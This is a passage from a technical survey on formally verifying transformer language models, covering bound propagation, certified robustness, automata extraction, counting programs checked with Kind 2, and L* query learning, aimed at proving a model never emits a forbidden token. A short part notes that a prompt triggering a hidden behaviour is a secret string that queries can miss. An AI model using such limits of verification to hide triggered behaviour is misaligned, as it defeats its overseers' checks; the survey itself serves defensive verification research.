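Deployed models use softmax rather than hard attention. In the setting without position encodings, for every fixed-precision softmax transformer there is a hard-attention transformer that recognizes the same language. But replacing softmax with hard attention in a trained model while keeping its weights produces a different model, so a proof about the new model would not be a guarantee for the original.

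Most deployed models let each position attend to itself. This makes the transformers in these theorems less expressive, so the languages they recognize are still regular. Without position encodings, such a model computes identical vectors for the first and second b of a string that begins with bb, so it cannot distinguish one initial b from two. Li and Cotterell trained transformers to recognize strings that begin with bb, with and without strict masking, which stops a position from attending to itself. The best model's accuracy was 100% with strict masking and 95.8% without it.

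Position encodings make a bigger difference. Yang and colleagues show that if the encodings repeat after a fixed number of positions, hard-attention transformers can also recognize some languages that are not star-free, such as (aa)\*, but still only regular ones. With other encodings, such as one that marks the middle of the string, a transformer can recognize non-regular languages like #aᵐ#bᵐ#, whose strings have equal numbers of a's and b's. Li and Cotterell leave open exactly what the common encodings add in fixed precision. GPT-2 has a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so an automaton can handle them by counting positions, but this may multiply its states by up to 1,024.

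The order of addition matters here too. Li and Cotterell's proof relies on small attention weights rounding to zero. If the software adds up the exponentials in softmax one at a time, rounding can stop the total from growing, so equal weights stop shrinking before they reach zero. An analyst would have to redo this part of the proof for the code that runs.

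## Bounding a transformer's computations over sets of inputs

A trained transformer's exact automaton is usually too large to build, but a sound analysis only has to cover everything the model can do. One way to do this is to run the network on a set of inputs at once, computing at each step a range that contains the result for every input in the set. If the top of a forbidden token's score range is too low for the decoding rule to allow that token, the model cannot produce it after any prefix in the set.

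### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation stores a lowest and a highest value for every number the network computes. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token, so for a set of tokens, the analysis takes the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, which form a box around the tokens' vectors. To add two ranges, the analysis adds their lower ends and their upper ends. To multiply them, it multiplies the ends in all four combinations and keeps the lowest and highest results. For a function that never decreases, it only has to apply the function to the two ends. The exponential in softmax is such a function, and so is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is common in feed-forward layers.

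Each step is sound, but the analysis loses track of how numbers depend on one another. Suppose a prefix has two tokens. The second is fixed, and the first comes from a set of tokens for which some number x in the model lies between −1 and 1. An attention head gives the first token a score of x and the second a score of 0, so softmax turns the scores into these weights:

w₁ = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) and w₂ = 1/(eˣ + 1).

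The head then averages the number 2 from the first token and the number 3 from the second, which gives 2w₁ + 3w₂. Each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the two always add up to 1, so the output lies between 2.27 and 2.73. Interval bounds don't include the constraint that the weights add up to 1. They allow both weights to be 0.27, or both to be 0.73, which gives a range from 1.34 to 3.66.

Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(output − 3), and the model can generate a forbidden token only if the result is positive. An average of 2 and 3 never exceeds 3, so the model never generates the token. The interval analysis gives an upper bound of 0.66 on the result, so it raises a false alarm.

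Splitting softmax into smaller steps makes this worse. The numerator eˣ lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and the denominator eˣ + 1 between 1.37 and 3.72. Dividing the first range by the second gives an upper bound of 1.99 on w₁, although no attention weight can exceed 1.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by bounding each number with linear functions of the input instead of constants. In the example, w₁ lies within 0.008 of 0.5 + 0.231x, and w₂ within 0.008 of 0.5 − 0.231x. Most of the dependence on x cancels in the output 2w₁ + 3w₂, which lies within 0.04 of 2.5 − 0.231x.

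| Method | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.27 | 2.73 |
| Interval bounds | 1.34 | 3.66 |
| Linear bounds | 2.23 | 2.77 |

The linear bounds stay below 3, so the false alarm disappears.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, were the first to extend linear bounds to transformers. Attention is difficult because it multiplies and divides numbers that all depend on the input. Suppose we need a lower bound for a product xy, where x is at least l and y is at least m. Then (x − l)(y − m) is never negative, and rearranging this gives

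xy ≥ mx + ly − lm.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y. A similar argument gives an upper bound. For softmax, Shi and colleagues bound each exponential above and below by a line, add up the bounds, and treat the division as multiplication by a reciprocal.

The upper ends of the ranges give another lower bound on xy. If x is at most u and y is at most v, then xy ≥ vx + uy − uv. When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the bound from the lower ends is 0, and the bound from the upper ends is x + y − 1. Either can be tighter, depending on x and y. Shi and colleagues always use the lower ends. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) takes a weighted average of the two bounds, which is still sound. It uses an optimizer to choose the weights that give the best final result.

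### What researchers have certified

Researchers have mainly used these methods to certify robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input do not change a classifier's answer. Shi and colleagues tested transformers of one to three layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They let one word's vector move in any direction and searched for the largest distance at which they could still prove that the answer stays the same. The table gives average distances for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 tokens. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the answer.

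| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer reduced the distance certified with interval bounds by a factor of at least 300. Linear bounds did much better, but the distance they certified still fell from 48% to 7% of the distance in the last column. Shi and colleagues also simplified the models' normalization step to get tighter bounds. They did not try large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

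*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier based on zonotopes. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the two-token example, x could be one of these unknowns, and the rounding error of 0.008 would be a multiple of another. Because the unknowns are shared, related quantities can cancel, as they did above. DeepT certified distances 28 times larger on average than the best earlier method did. It was the first to certify transformers on long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking all the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

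Later work has mostly tightened the bounds on individual steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), for example, improved the bounds for softmax and tested them on small networks that classify handwritten digits or the sentiment of sentences. Liu and colleagues tested ten models with up to six layers, including TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. On six-layer models, they certified distances up to 3.6 times larger than with the method of Shi and colleagues. The average time on one dataset rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. They write that transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage".

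All these verifiers can raise false alarms, as Sälzer and colleagues point out.

A certified distance can also be hard to interpret, because most vectors near a word's vector do not belong to any word. The certified region may therefore contain no other text that a user could type. *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* calls this mismatch between regions of vectors and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap. A guarantee over prompts needs regions that contain the vectors of particular strings.

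### Certifying a set of strings

The closest link to verifying string programs comes from work on LSTMs. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) let the analyst describe the allowed changes as a small program, using a language from their earlier paper, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). Each rule in a program specifies which words it matches, what may replace them, and how often it may apply. For example, one rule might delete "to" or "the" at most once, and another replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" at most once. Together, these rules allow nine strings for the input "to the movie".

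The number of strings can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Zhang and colleagues' system, ARC, analyzes them in groups instead of running the LSTM on each one. It processes the original text from left to right and groups the possible changed versions by length and by how many times each rule has been applied. For each group, it stores one box that contains the LSTM's memory for every version.

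After "to the", one box describes the unchanged text. Another covers "to" and "the", the two versions with one deletion. ARC then extends each box with "movie". If the replacement rule has not been applied yet, ARC also extends the box with a box around the vectors of "film" and "movies". At the end, it has four boxes, one for each combination of rules used. If the LSTM gives the right answer at every point in all four boxes, it gives the right answer for all nine strings. For a fixed set of rules, the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the text.

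ARC's method is very similar to the abstract interpretation of string programs. A finite automaton accepts the changed strings, and each of its states consists of a position in the text and a record of the rules used. ARC attaches a box of numerical ranges to each state. Merging versions loses precision. For example, the ranges 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 become 1 to 12.

Certified sets can be very large and still be a tiny share of all prompts. If each word in a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of eight synonyms, the set contains 9^20, or about 10^19, sentences. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. More importantly, all the certified sentences are variations on one sentence that the analyst chose.

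*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) comes closer to covering every input, but on an artificial task. An LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a text were the same, and the analysis allowed every word in between to be any word in the vocabulary. The interval bounds proved the answer correct for all 1,000 test examples. The LSTM was trained on texts of 3 to 10 words with a method that rewards tight bounds, and the task requires it to ignore the middle words.

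An analyst could try the same with a language model. A box around the vectors of all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens, placed at every position, covers all prompts of a given length. But the bounds would almost certainly be too loose to exclude anything, since current methods give overly loose bounds after a few layers even when only one word's vector varies slightly. If the analysis loses all information before the model's last step, it can prove little more than the linear programming test by Grivas and colleagues, which considers every final vector within a fixed range.

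Smaller boxes would give tighter bounds, but there would be far too many. With the vocabulary divided into ten groups, prompts of 100 tokens need 10^100 boxes. An exact method is unlikely to avoid this for every model, given the NP-completeness result of Yu, Liu and colleagues for prompts of limited length.

### Turning regions into states

For a recurrent network, an analyst can sometimes use finitely many boxes to cover all the memory values that prompts of any length can produce. Each box can then become a state of an automaton, because the network's next memory value depends only on its current one and the next token.

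Take a network whose memory is a single number h, which starts at 0. On an a, the new value is h/2 + 1, and on a b, it is h/2. The value always stays at or above 0 and below 2. We can divide this range into two regions and compute where each token leads:

| Region | On a | On b |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 0 ≤ h < 1 | 1 ≤ h < 1.5 (High) | 0 ≤ h < 0.5 (Low) |
| High: 1 ≤ h < 2 | 1.5 ≤ h < 2 (High) | 0.5 ≤ h < 1 (Low) |

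This is a two-state DFA in which "High" means that the last token was an a. If the model admits some token only when h is at least 1, four small calculations prove that this token can only follow an a, however long the prefix is.

If the regions are chosen less well, a token might lead from one region into parts of two others. The automaton then needs transitions to both, which keeps it sound but may cause false alarms. Grouping similar memories without such calculations does not give a sound automaton. For some networks, no choice of regions will work, because the emptiness problem for recurrent networks is undecidable in general, as Bollig covers in the lecture notes.

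Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied this kind of guarantee for small state-space models. These are recurrent networks, such as Mamba, that update each number in their memory by the rule

h ← a·h + u.

Each layer computes a, which lies between 0 and 1, and u from its most recent inputs. Suppose that a always lies within a_r of a_c, and u within u_r of u_c. If a_c + a_r is less than 1, the analysis can use a box with

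centre c = u_c/(1 − a_c) and radius (a_r·|c| + u_r)/(1 − a_c − a_r).

Once h is inside this box, no allowed input can move it out. In the example above, a is always 1/2 and u lies between 0 and 1, so the box has centre 1 and radius 1. It therefore spans the range from 0 to 2, which we can calculate without following any particular prefix. Xie and Alanwar widen the box to include the values h takes on its way there from the starting value, and carry the result through several layers.

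They tested this on two-layer models that classify film reviews. The strongest property they tried to prove was that text of any length, made only of tokens from a given set, could not change the model's answer when placed before the review. When the set contained a single neutral token, they proved this for 85.5% of 200 reviews with Mamba and 75.7% with a similar model, even if words in the review could be replaced with synonyms. With sets of 8 or 64 tokens, they could not prove it for any review.

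The models in this test had been trained to give tight bounds, with a limit on how long they could retain information. They retained no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 further tokens. Losing information this way makes a model easier to certify but less useful for long texts.

Boxes worked much worse on LSTMs and on GRUs, another common type of recurrent network. When a single token could change, the boxes certified no reviews if that token was 128 or more positions from the end. In most of these networks, the effect of a small change gradually fades, but the interval bounds grow at every step. An analyst can therefore build an automaton from regions for a recurrent network, but it may be too imprecise to prove anything.

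### Why a transformer lacks a transition function

The obvious version of this approach fails for a transformer because two prefixes with the same final vector can have different final vectors once the same token is added to each. Suppose a one-layer model without position encodings has a head that gives every token in the prefix the same weight, so that it computes the share of a's. The prefixes ab and aabb both end in b and have a share of 1/2, so the model computes the same final vector for both. If the next token is a, the share becomes 2/3 for the first prefix but 3/5 for the second.

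Attention computes the next final vector using the stored vectors of all the earlier tokens, as well as the next token. Two prefixes can have the same final vector but different stored vectors, so adding the same token to both can produce different final vectors. If we divide the space of final vectors into regions, we therefore can't compute the transitions from the regions alone.

In this example, we could fix the problem by adding the length of the prefix to the state. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024), by the three researchers behind ARC, gives a more general solution for one layer. An attention head compares a vector computed from the last token, called the query q, with a key vector kᵢ for each position i. It then returns A/B, where

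A = Σ e^(q·kᵢ)·vᵢ and B = Σ e^(q·kᵢ),

and vᵢ is the vector that position i contributes to the average. Each new token adds one term to each sum. For a fixed query, A and B can therefore serve as the memory of a recurrent network. The paper uses an equivalent form of these sums to extend ARC to transformers, including changes that insert or delete words.

This doesn't yet give a small automaton for all prefixes. The query depends on the last token, which changes at every step, so the state must contain the sums for every possible query. A one-layer model without position encodings has one query per token in the vocabulary, which would be 50,257 queries with GPT-2's vocabulary. In a second layer, the query can depend on the whole prefix, so there can be enormously many possible queries.

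Even the sums for one query are hard to divide into finitely many regions. B grows with every token, so at least one region has to contain all values above some limit. In that region, the abstraction no longer records how long the prefix is, so the analysis can't use the length to bound how much one more token can change the average. It may allow a few tokens to move the average from one extreme to the other, even after a prefix of a million tokens.

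Some tasks that suit attention need very large automata. One is reversing a string, which *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) discusses. A machine that cannot look back at its input must distinguish all 2^n binary strings of length n before it writes the first letter of the answer, so it needs about 10^15 states for strings of 50 letters. A network with attention can look up each letter when it needs it. In the paper's experiments, an LSTM with attention learned to reverse short strings perfectly but failed on longer ones.

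### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

Interval and linear bounds are computed the same way for every network. If researchers know how a particular transformer solves its task, they may be able to prove more with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, whose task, Max-of-K, was to output the largest of K numbers. The aim was to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs.

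The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are about 16.8 million inputs, and this proof gives the exact accuracy. With K = 10, there are about 10^18 inputs, which is too many to run.

A shorter proof can use the model's mechanism. A one-layer model can solve the task by attending mainly to the largest number and copying it to the output. If the largest number's attention score is at least 3 higher than that of any smaller number, then with K = 4 it gets at least e³/(e³ + 3), or 87%, of the attention. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, the analyst can verify this gap by checking every combination of the last number, the largest number and one other, of which there are at most 262,144, whatever K is. The analyst then bounds how much the remaining attention (at most 13%) and the last number's own vector can affect the output.

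The shorter proof may cover fewer inputs. Consecutive numbers often have similar scores, so the gap might be too small for the proof whenever an input contains both the largest number and the one just below it. If the analyst counts all those inputs as possible errors and proves the rest correct, the accuracy bound is 93.9%, even if the model never makes a mistake. A guarantee over all prompts would also have to cover the other 6.1%.

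The paper compares proofs that use different amounts of understanding of the model, and reports preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. A proof based on a wrong or incomplete explanation gives a looser bound, so the bound's tightness also measures how well the explanation fits the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and lists two later papers that use it, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

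The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. It may look like random noise and have little effect on most inputs, but a worst-case proof must allow for all of it pushing towards the wrong answer. If four such parts could each reduce the gap of 3 by 0.5, the proof could guarantee a gap of only 1. The guaranteed attention on the largest number would then fall from 87% to 48%. These losses add up over longer computations, and the paper had not yet covered models with feed-forward layers or normalization. The paper suggests replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for typical inputs, but such estimates could not show that no bad prompt exists.

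## Verifying a counting program in place of the transformer

The work on Max-of-K showed that proofs about a network get shorter when researchers know how it solves its task. Researchers can go further by writing the solution as a short program and verifying that instead, since tools for checking programs are far more mature than tools for checking transformers. The result is a guarantee for the transformer only if the program and the network behave alike, and showing that they do is the hard part.

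### Programs that count

RASP is a programming language from 2021 with operations modeled on a transformer's, such as selecting earlier positions and combining their contents. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced C-RASP, or counting RASP, a version that combines information from different positions only by counting.

A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each of which has a value at every position of the string. For some rules the value is true or false, and for others it is a whole number. The expression #(P) is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where P is true. Rules can also add, subtract and compare counts. The program accepts a string if its last rule is true at the last position.

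Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a program for balanced brackets as their first example:

```
L := #( [ )
R := #( ] )
V := L < R
D := #(V) = 0  and  L = R
```

L and R count the opening and closing brackets. V is true wherever there have been too many closing brackets. On the string `[]][`, the rules have these values:

| | `[` | `]` | `]` | `[` |
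|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V | no | no | yes | no |
| #(V) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | no | yes | no | no |

At the end there are two brackets of each kind, but #(V) is 1 because of the third symbol, so the program rejects the string.

For the toy model, one rule describes the guard language of k:

```
K := 1 ≤ #(a)  and  not k
```

Here "not k" means that the current token, which is the last one of the prefix, is not k.

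### Where counting and automata differ

No DFA recognizes balanced brackets of unlimited depth, but a C-RASP program can do so with four rules because its counts can grow without limit. C-RASP can also recognize the strings with n a's, then n b's, then n c's, which the context-free grammars in Minamide's tool cannot describe exactly.

C-RASP cannot express some languages that a two-state DFA recognizes, such as parity, the set of strings with an even number of a's. A C-RASP program can count the a's but cannot test whether the count is even. The version that Jiang and colleagues use can test whether a *position* is even, which is enough for strings made only of a's but not for strings that mix a's with other letters.

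Another example is the flip-flop language, which contains the strings over the letters a, b and e whose last letter other than e is b. A DFA can recognize it with two states, moving to one on b, to the other on a, and staying where it is on e. Counting the a's and b's doesn't show which came last.

Transformers have trouble with the same languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language. In its experiments, transformers trained on short strings stayed accurate on much longer ones when the language was in C-RASP, but their accuracy collapsed when it was not. C-RASP is therefore a plausible language for describing what transformers learn. But this evidence is about which tasks transformers can learn, and we can't use it to predict the mistakes of a particular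 trained model.

### Checking a program with Kind 2

Many claims about programs have the form "Q accepts every string that P accepts". For the toy, the claim that k never follows a prefix without an a means that the program `1 ≤ #(a)` accepts every string that K accepts.

To check such claims automatically, Jiang and colleagues translate both programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems. A Lustre variable is an infinite stream of values, one for each time step. The translated programs read one symbol per step, and each count becomes a running total. For #(V), the translation is:

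```
Nv = if V then 1 else 0;
Cv = (0 -> pre(Cv)) + Nv;
```

The expression `pre(Cv)` is the value of Cv one step earlier, and `0 ->` supplies a zero at the first step, which has no earlier value. Because streams never end, the translation adds an end marker after each string and then repeats a filler symbol forever. When the marker arrives, if P accepted at the previous step, Q must have accepted at that step too.

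A verification tool called Kind 2 then tries to prove that this condition holds for every input stream. Covering strings of every length requires induction, which combines a fact about the first step with a fact about each later step. For example, one claim is that the bracket program accepts no string starting with a closing bracket. After that first bracket, V is true and Cv is 1. Every later step adds 0 or 1 to Cv, so Cv never returns to 0 and D is never true.

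If the claim is false, Kind 2 can return an input stream that violates it, and this stream translates back into a string. For example, if someone simplified the bracket program by dropping V and testing only whether L = R, comparing the two versions might give the counterexample `][`, which only the simplified program accepts.

Kind 2 cannot settle every claim, and on some programs it will run until someone stops it. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that it is undecidable whether a C-RASP program accepts any string at all. Like the proof by Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues for softmax transformers, theirs encodes equations between whole numbers by how many times each letter appears in a string. The encoding needs only programs that count the positions where some comparison of counts is true. The bracket program is one of these,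 because #(V) counts the positions where L < R.

### Learning programs from examples

Jiang and colleagues also search for programs automatically, using simulated annealing, which starts with a program and repeatedly changes one rule at random. Each program gets a penalty of 1,000 for every example it classifies wrongly, 200 for every unused rule and 100 for every unit of program size. The search keeps any change that does not raise the total penalty, and keeps a change that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T gradually falls. With the published settings, T starts at 1 and the smallest possible increase is 100, so the search almost never accepts a worse program.

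The experiments covered 18 languages within C-RASP, with 1,000 examples of up to 100 symbols for each. The search used 80% of the examples, and the rest were kept for testing. For balanced brackets, a four-second search found a program that was right on 99.5% of the test examples. That accuracy is impressive for such a short search, but it does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

Adding Kind 2 to the loop closes this gap. In verified minimization, the user supplies a correct program, and the search looks for a smaller one that accepts the same strings. Whenever Kind 2 finds a string on which the two programs differ, the loop adds it to the examples and resumes the search. In constrained learning, the user supplies labelled examples and a partial specification. The learned program must fit all the examples and accept only strings that the specification allows.

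The table gives the total time for searching and checking in some of the tests, with a limit of 300 seconds.

| Language | Verified minimization | Constrained learning |
|---|---|---|
| a's followed by b's | 55 s | 19 s |
| Majority (compares two counts) | 25 s | 70 s |
| Brackets nested at most 2 deep | 155 s | 117 s |
| Balanced brackets of any depth | 69 s | timeout |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | 131 s | timeout |
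| Brackets nested at most 12 deep | timeout | timeout |

Minimization succeeded on 15 of the 18 languages and constrained learning on 11. As expected, the search also failed on four languages that C-RASP cannot express. On parity, the best program classified 83% of the training examples correctly.

When the loop succeeds, the program provably meets its specification on every string, but the specification may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe one of their languages as the strings that contain an a, while the program they list for it tests for a b. This is probably a slip in the write-up. Kind 2 could still prove another program equivalent to the listed one, and neither would recognize the intended language.

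### From the program back to the network

The programs come from examples and specifications, and neither procedure involves a transformer. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealized transformers.

For comparison, transformers were trained on many of the same languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols. For brackets nested at most two deep, the transformer was right on only 66.8% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols. The verified program for this language is right on all of them. Kind 2 can therefore prove claims about the program that are false for the transformer.

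Rounding also makes the transformer differ from the counting program. Yang and colleagues describe C-RASP as equivalent to transformers whose attention uses more bits as the string gets longer. At fixed precision, the transformers they study match only a fragment of C-RASP that can express only regular languages, so none of these transformers can agree with the bracket program on every string.

A program that over-approximates the guard language of a forbidden token would be enough for a guarantee, even if it did not agree perfectly with the transformer. But proving that it over-approximates this language still requires analyzing the transformer's weights.

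One way around the problem is to start from the program, since *Counting Like Transformers* shows how to compile a C-RASP program into a softmax transformer. The program's guarantees then hold for the transformer as long as its arithmetic is precise enough. It is even simpler to run the verified program without the network. Both approaches work for checking brackets, but nobody has a program that could replace a language model.

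### Recovering programs from trained transformers

Some researchers design transformers that are easy to convert into code. In a 2023 design called Transformer Programs, training gradually forces every part of the network to make discrete choices, so the trained network can be written out as Python code. The network and the code are designed to compute the same thing, so a proof about one should apply to the other.

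Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested such models on small tasks in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. One model had to label each number in a list with how often it occurs. Its program was right on every sampled test, but given seven copies of 4, it answered 6. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly, but 7 was not among its possible outputs because no training example had needed that answer.

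A second model with a similar design failed on 42 of the 335,922 lists of one to seven numbers drawn from six values. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with higher counts, five retrained models were right on all 335,922. Because they ran every input, this is a worst-case guarantee for a trained network, though over a tiny set of inputs. On a related task, a logical solver needed about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours.

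The conversion has to come after the network's choices have become discrete. Partway through training on addition, one model got 90.5% of answers right, while the program extracted from it then got 14.2% right.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) also use a specially designed transformer, but they fit short formulas to its parts instead of copying out its computation. They measure the resulting programs' accuracy and average error on test data. Most reached 100% accuracy, and the one for balanced brackets reached 98%.

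Ordinary transformers are harder to convert. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) study small GPT-2-type models. They prove that such a model has an exact translation into a RASP-like language if its normalization steps, which rescale vectors, are linear. The translation creates a separate variable for every path information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines.

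Huang and colleagues then remove every line that makes little difference to the output. For this model, only three lines remained. The first computes the share of each character in the string, and the program then predicts the character with the largest share. For brackets nested at most four deep, they recovered a program that allows a closing bracket only if opening brackets have outnumbered closing ones so far, much like Jiang and colleagues' program.

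The pruned program is no longer an exact translation, and normalization is only approximately linear in practice. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the program and the model on random strings of up to 150 tokens and measured how often the two made the same predictions at every scored position. Counting 90% agreement as success, they recovered programs for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which models stayed accurate on longer strings, and for none of the other three.

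They also prove that, with rounding and some restrictions on the weights and position information, their language expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP. So in principle, someone could check some recovered programs with Kind 2. But a program with 90% agreement can still predict differently from the transformer on one random string in ten, and an attacker could look for those strings.

Huang and colleagues did not try their method on large language models, which they think are unlikely to correspond to simple programs as a whole. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead replaced individual attention heads with Python programs, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. They had a language model write programs that predict where each head attends, and used the best ones. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how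 badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. The rest of the network still consisted of ordinary weights, so they had no complete program to verify.

None of these results bounds the disagreement between a program and an ordinary transformer over all inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest. It proves that the output of part of a network stays within a chosen tolerance of the whole network's output. The proofs cover every input in continuous regions around selected examples, but not all possible strings, and they replace the network with a smaller network, not a program.

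Testing all short strings would not be enough either. Suppose two C-RASP programs of a given size agree on every string up to some length. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute, for every program size, a length large enough to guarantee that the programs agree on all strings. They can compute such a length for their fixed-precision transformers, but it grows exponentially with model size, and the number of strings to test grows exponentially with that length.

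## Learning an automaton by asking the model questions

An analyst can run a model to test whether it admits a given token after a given prefix, and could try to build an automaton from many such tests instead of analyzing the weights. Each test is a membership query, which checks whether a string belongs to a language, such as the guard language of a token. Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced L\*, the best-known method for choosing the strings. L\* also needs equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed automaton agrees with the model on every string and, if it doesn't, return a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree.

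### How L\* builds an automaton

L\* records the answers to its questions in an observation table. Each row is labeled with a string and each column with an ending, and each entry is the answer for the string followed by the ending. The strings in the upper part of the table stand for states. The lower part contains the same strings extended by one letter, which gives the transitions.

Take the strings over a and b with an even number of a's. At first, the upper part contains only the empty string, and the only ending is empty too:

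| Part | String | Even number of a's? |
|---|---|---|
| upper | empty | yes |
| lower | a | no |
| lower | b | yes |

A table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. This table is not closed, because the upper part has no row with "no". L\* therefore moves a to the upper part and adds aa and ab below:

| Part | String | Even number of a's? |
|---|---|---|
| upper | empty | yes |
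| upper | a | no |
| lower | b | yes |
| lower | aa | yes |
| lower | ab | no |

The table is now closed, so L\* can use it to build an automaton, called the hypothesis. Each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state. The string ab has the same row as a, so the automaton stays in the "no" state when it reads b. The hypothesis is the correct two-state DFA, so the equivalence query returns yes.

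L\* gets every two-state language right at the first attempt, but a language with three states can need a counterexample. One such language is the guard language of k in the toy model, which consists of the prefixes that contain an a and do not end in k. The same steps lead to this hypothesis:

```
start --> X --- a ---> Y
            <-- k ---

Loops: X on b and k, Y on a and b.  Final state: Y.
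```

The hypothesis treats ak like the empty string. It rejects akb, but the toy admits k after akb, so akb is a counterexample. L\* adds akb and its prefixes a and ak to the upper part.

The table now has a different problem. The empty string and ak have the same row, "no". If we add b to each, we get b, which has the answer "no", and akb, which has the answer "yes". A table is consistent if strings with equal rows in the upper part still have equal rows after we add the same letter to both. This one is inconsistent, so L\* adds b as a second ending:

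| Part | Strings | As they stand | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | empty | no | no |
| upper | a, akb | yes | yes |
| upper | ak | no | yes |
| lower | b, k | no | no |
| lower | aa, ab, aka, akba, akbb | yes | yes |
| lower | akk, akbk | no | yes |

The table is closed and consistent again. Its three distinct rows give three states, and the hypothesis is the toy's DFA with N and Nk merged. This time, the equivalence query returns yes.

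Two strings with different rows must lead to different states in any DFA for the language, so a hypothesis never has more states than the smallest correct DFA. Every counterexample adds at least one state to the next hypothesis. If that smallest DFA has m states, L\* therefore finds it with at most m equivalence queries. If the language is not regular, the hypotheses grow without limit.

The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a version of L\* that uses binary search to find one new state and one new ending in each counterexample. It needs at most about m²(1 + s) + m log₂ n membership queries, where m is the number of states, s is the number of letters, and n is the length of the longest counterexample. For a DFA with 100 states over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the first term is about 500 million. Running that many queries takes a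 lot of compute but is possible with a small model.

### The equivalence query is the hard part

Suppose an analyst wants to prove that a model never generates some token t. L\* begins by testing the empty prefix and all prefixes of one token. If the model doesn't admit t after any of these, the first hypothesis is a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The first equivalence query is then whether t is inadmissible after every prefix, which is the analyst's original question. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that this question is EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers.

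Membership queries alone cannot replace the equivalence query. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers languages that contain a single secret string of n binary digits. A DFA for such a language needs only n + 2 states, but a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find it. In the proof, an opponent answers no to every membership query and chooses the secret string only at the end. Each answer rules out at most one string, so the learner has to query all but one. Equivalence queries answered only with yes or no don't help either. L\* can learn these languages quickly only because a counterexample reveals the secret string.

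A prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour is a secret string of this kind. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 1.6 × 10^28 possible triggers of six tokens.

### Random sampling

The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is to draw random strings and compare the hypothesis with the model on each one. Angluin shows that this gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the final automaton is wrong on at most a fraction ε of strings from the sampled distribution.

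In the form that Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) use in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the i-th equivalence query needs

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

samples. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of strings, the chance that q samples all miss the errors is at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). With the number of samples above, this is δ/2ⁱ. Adding up δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on gives at most δ, however many hypotheses L\* tries.

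For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the tenth query needs 11,537 samples. This number does not depend on the size of the vocabulary or the automaton, so sampling takes very little compute.

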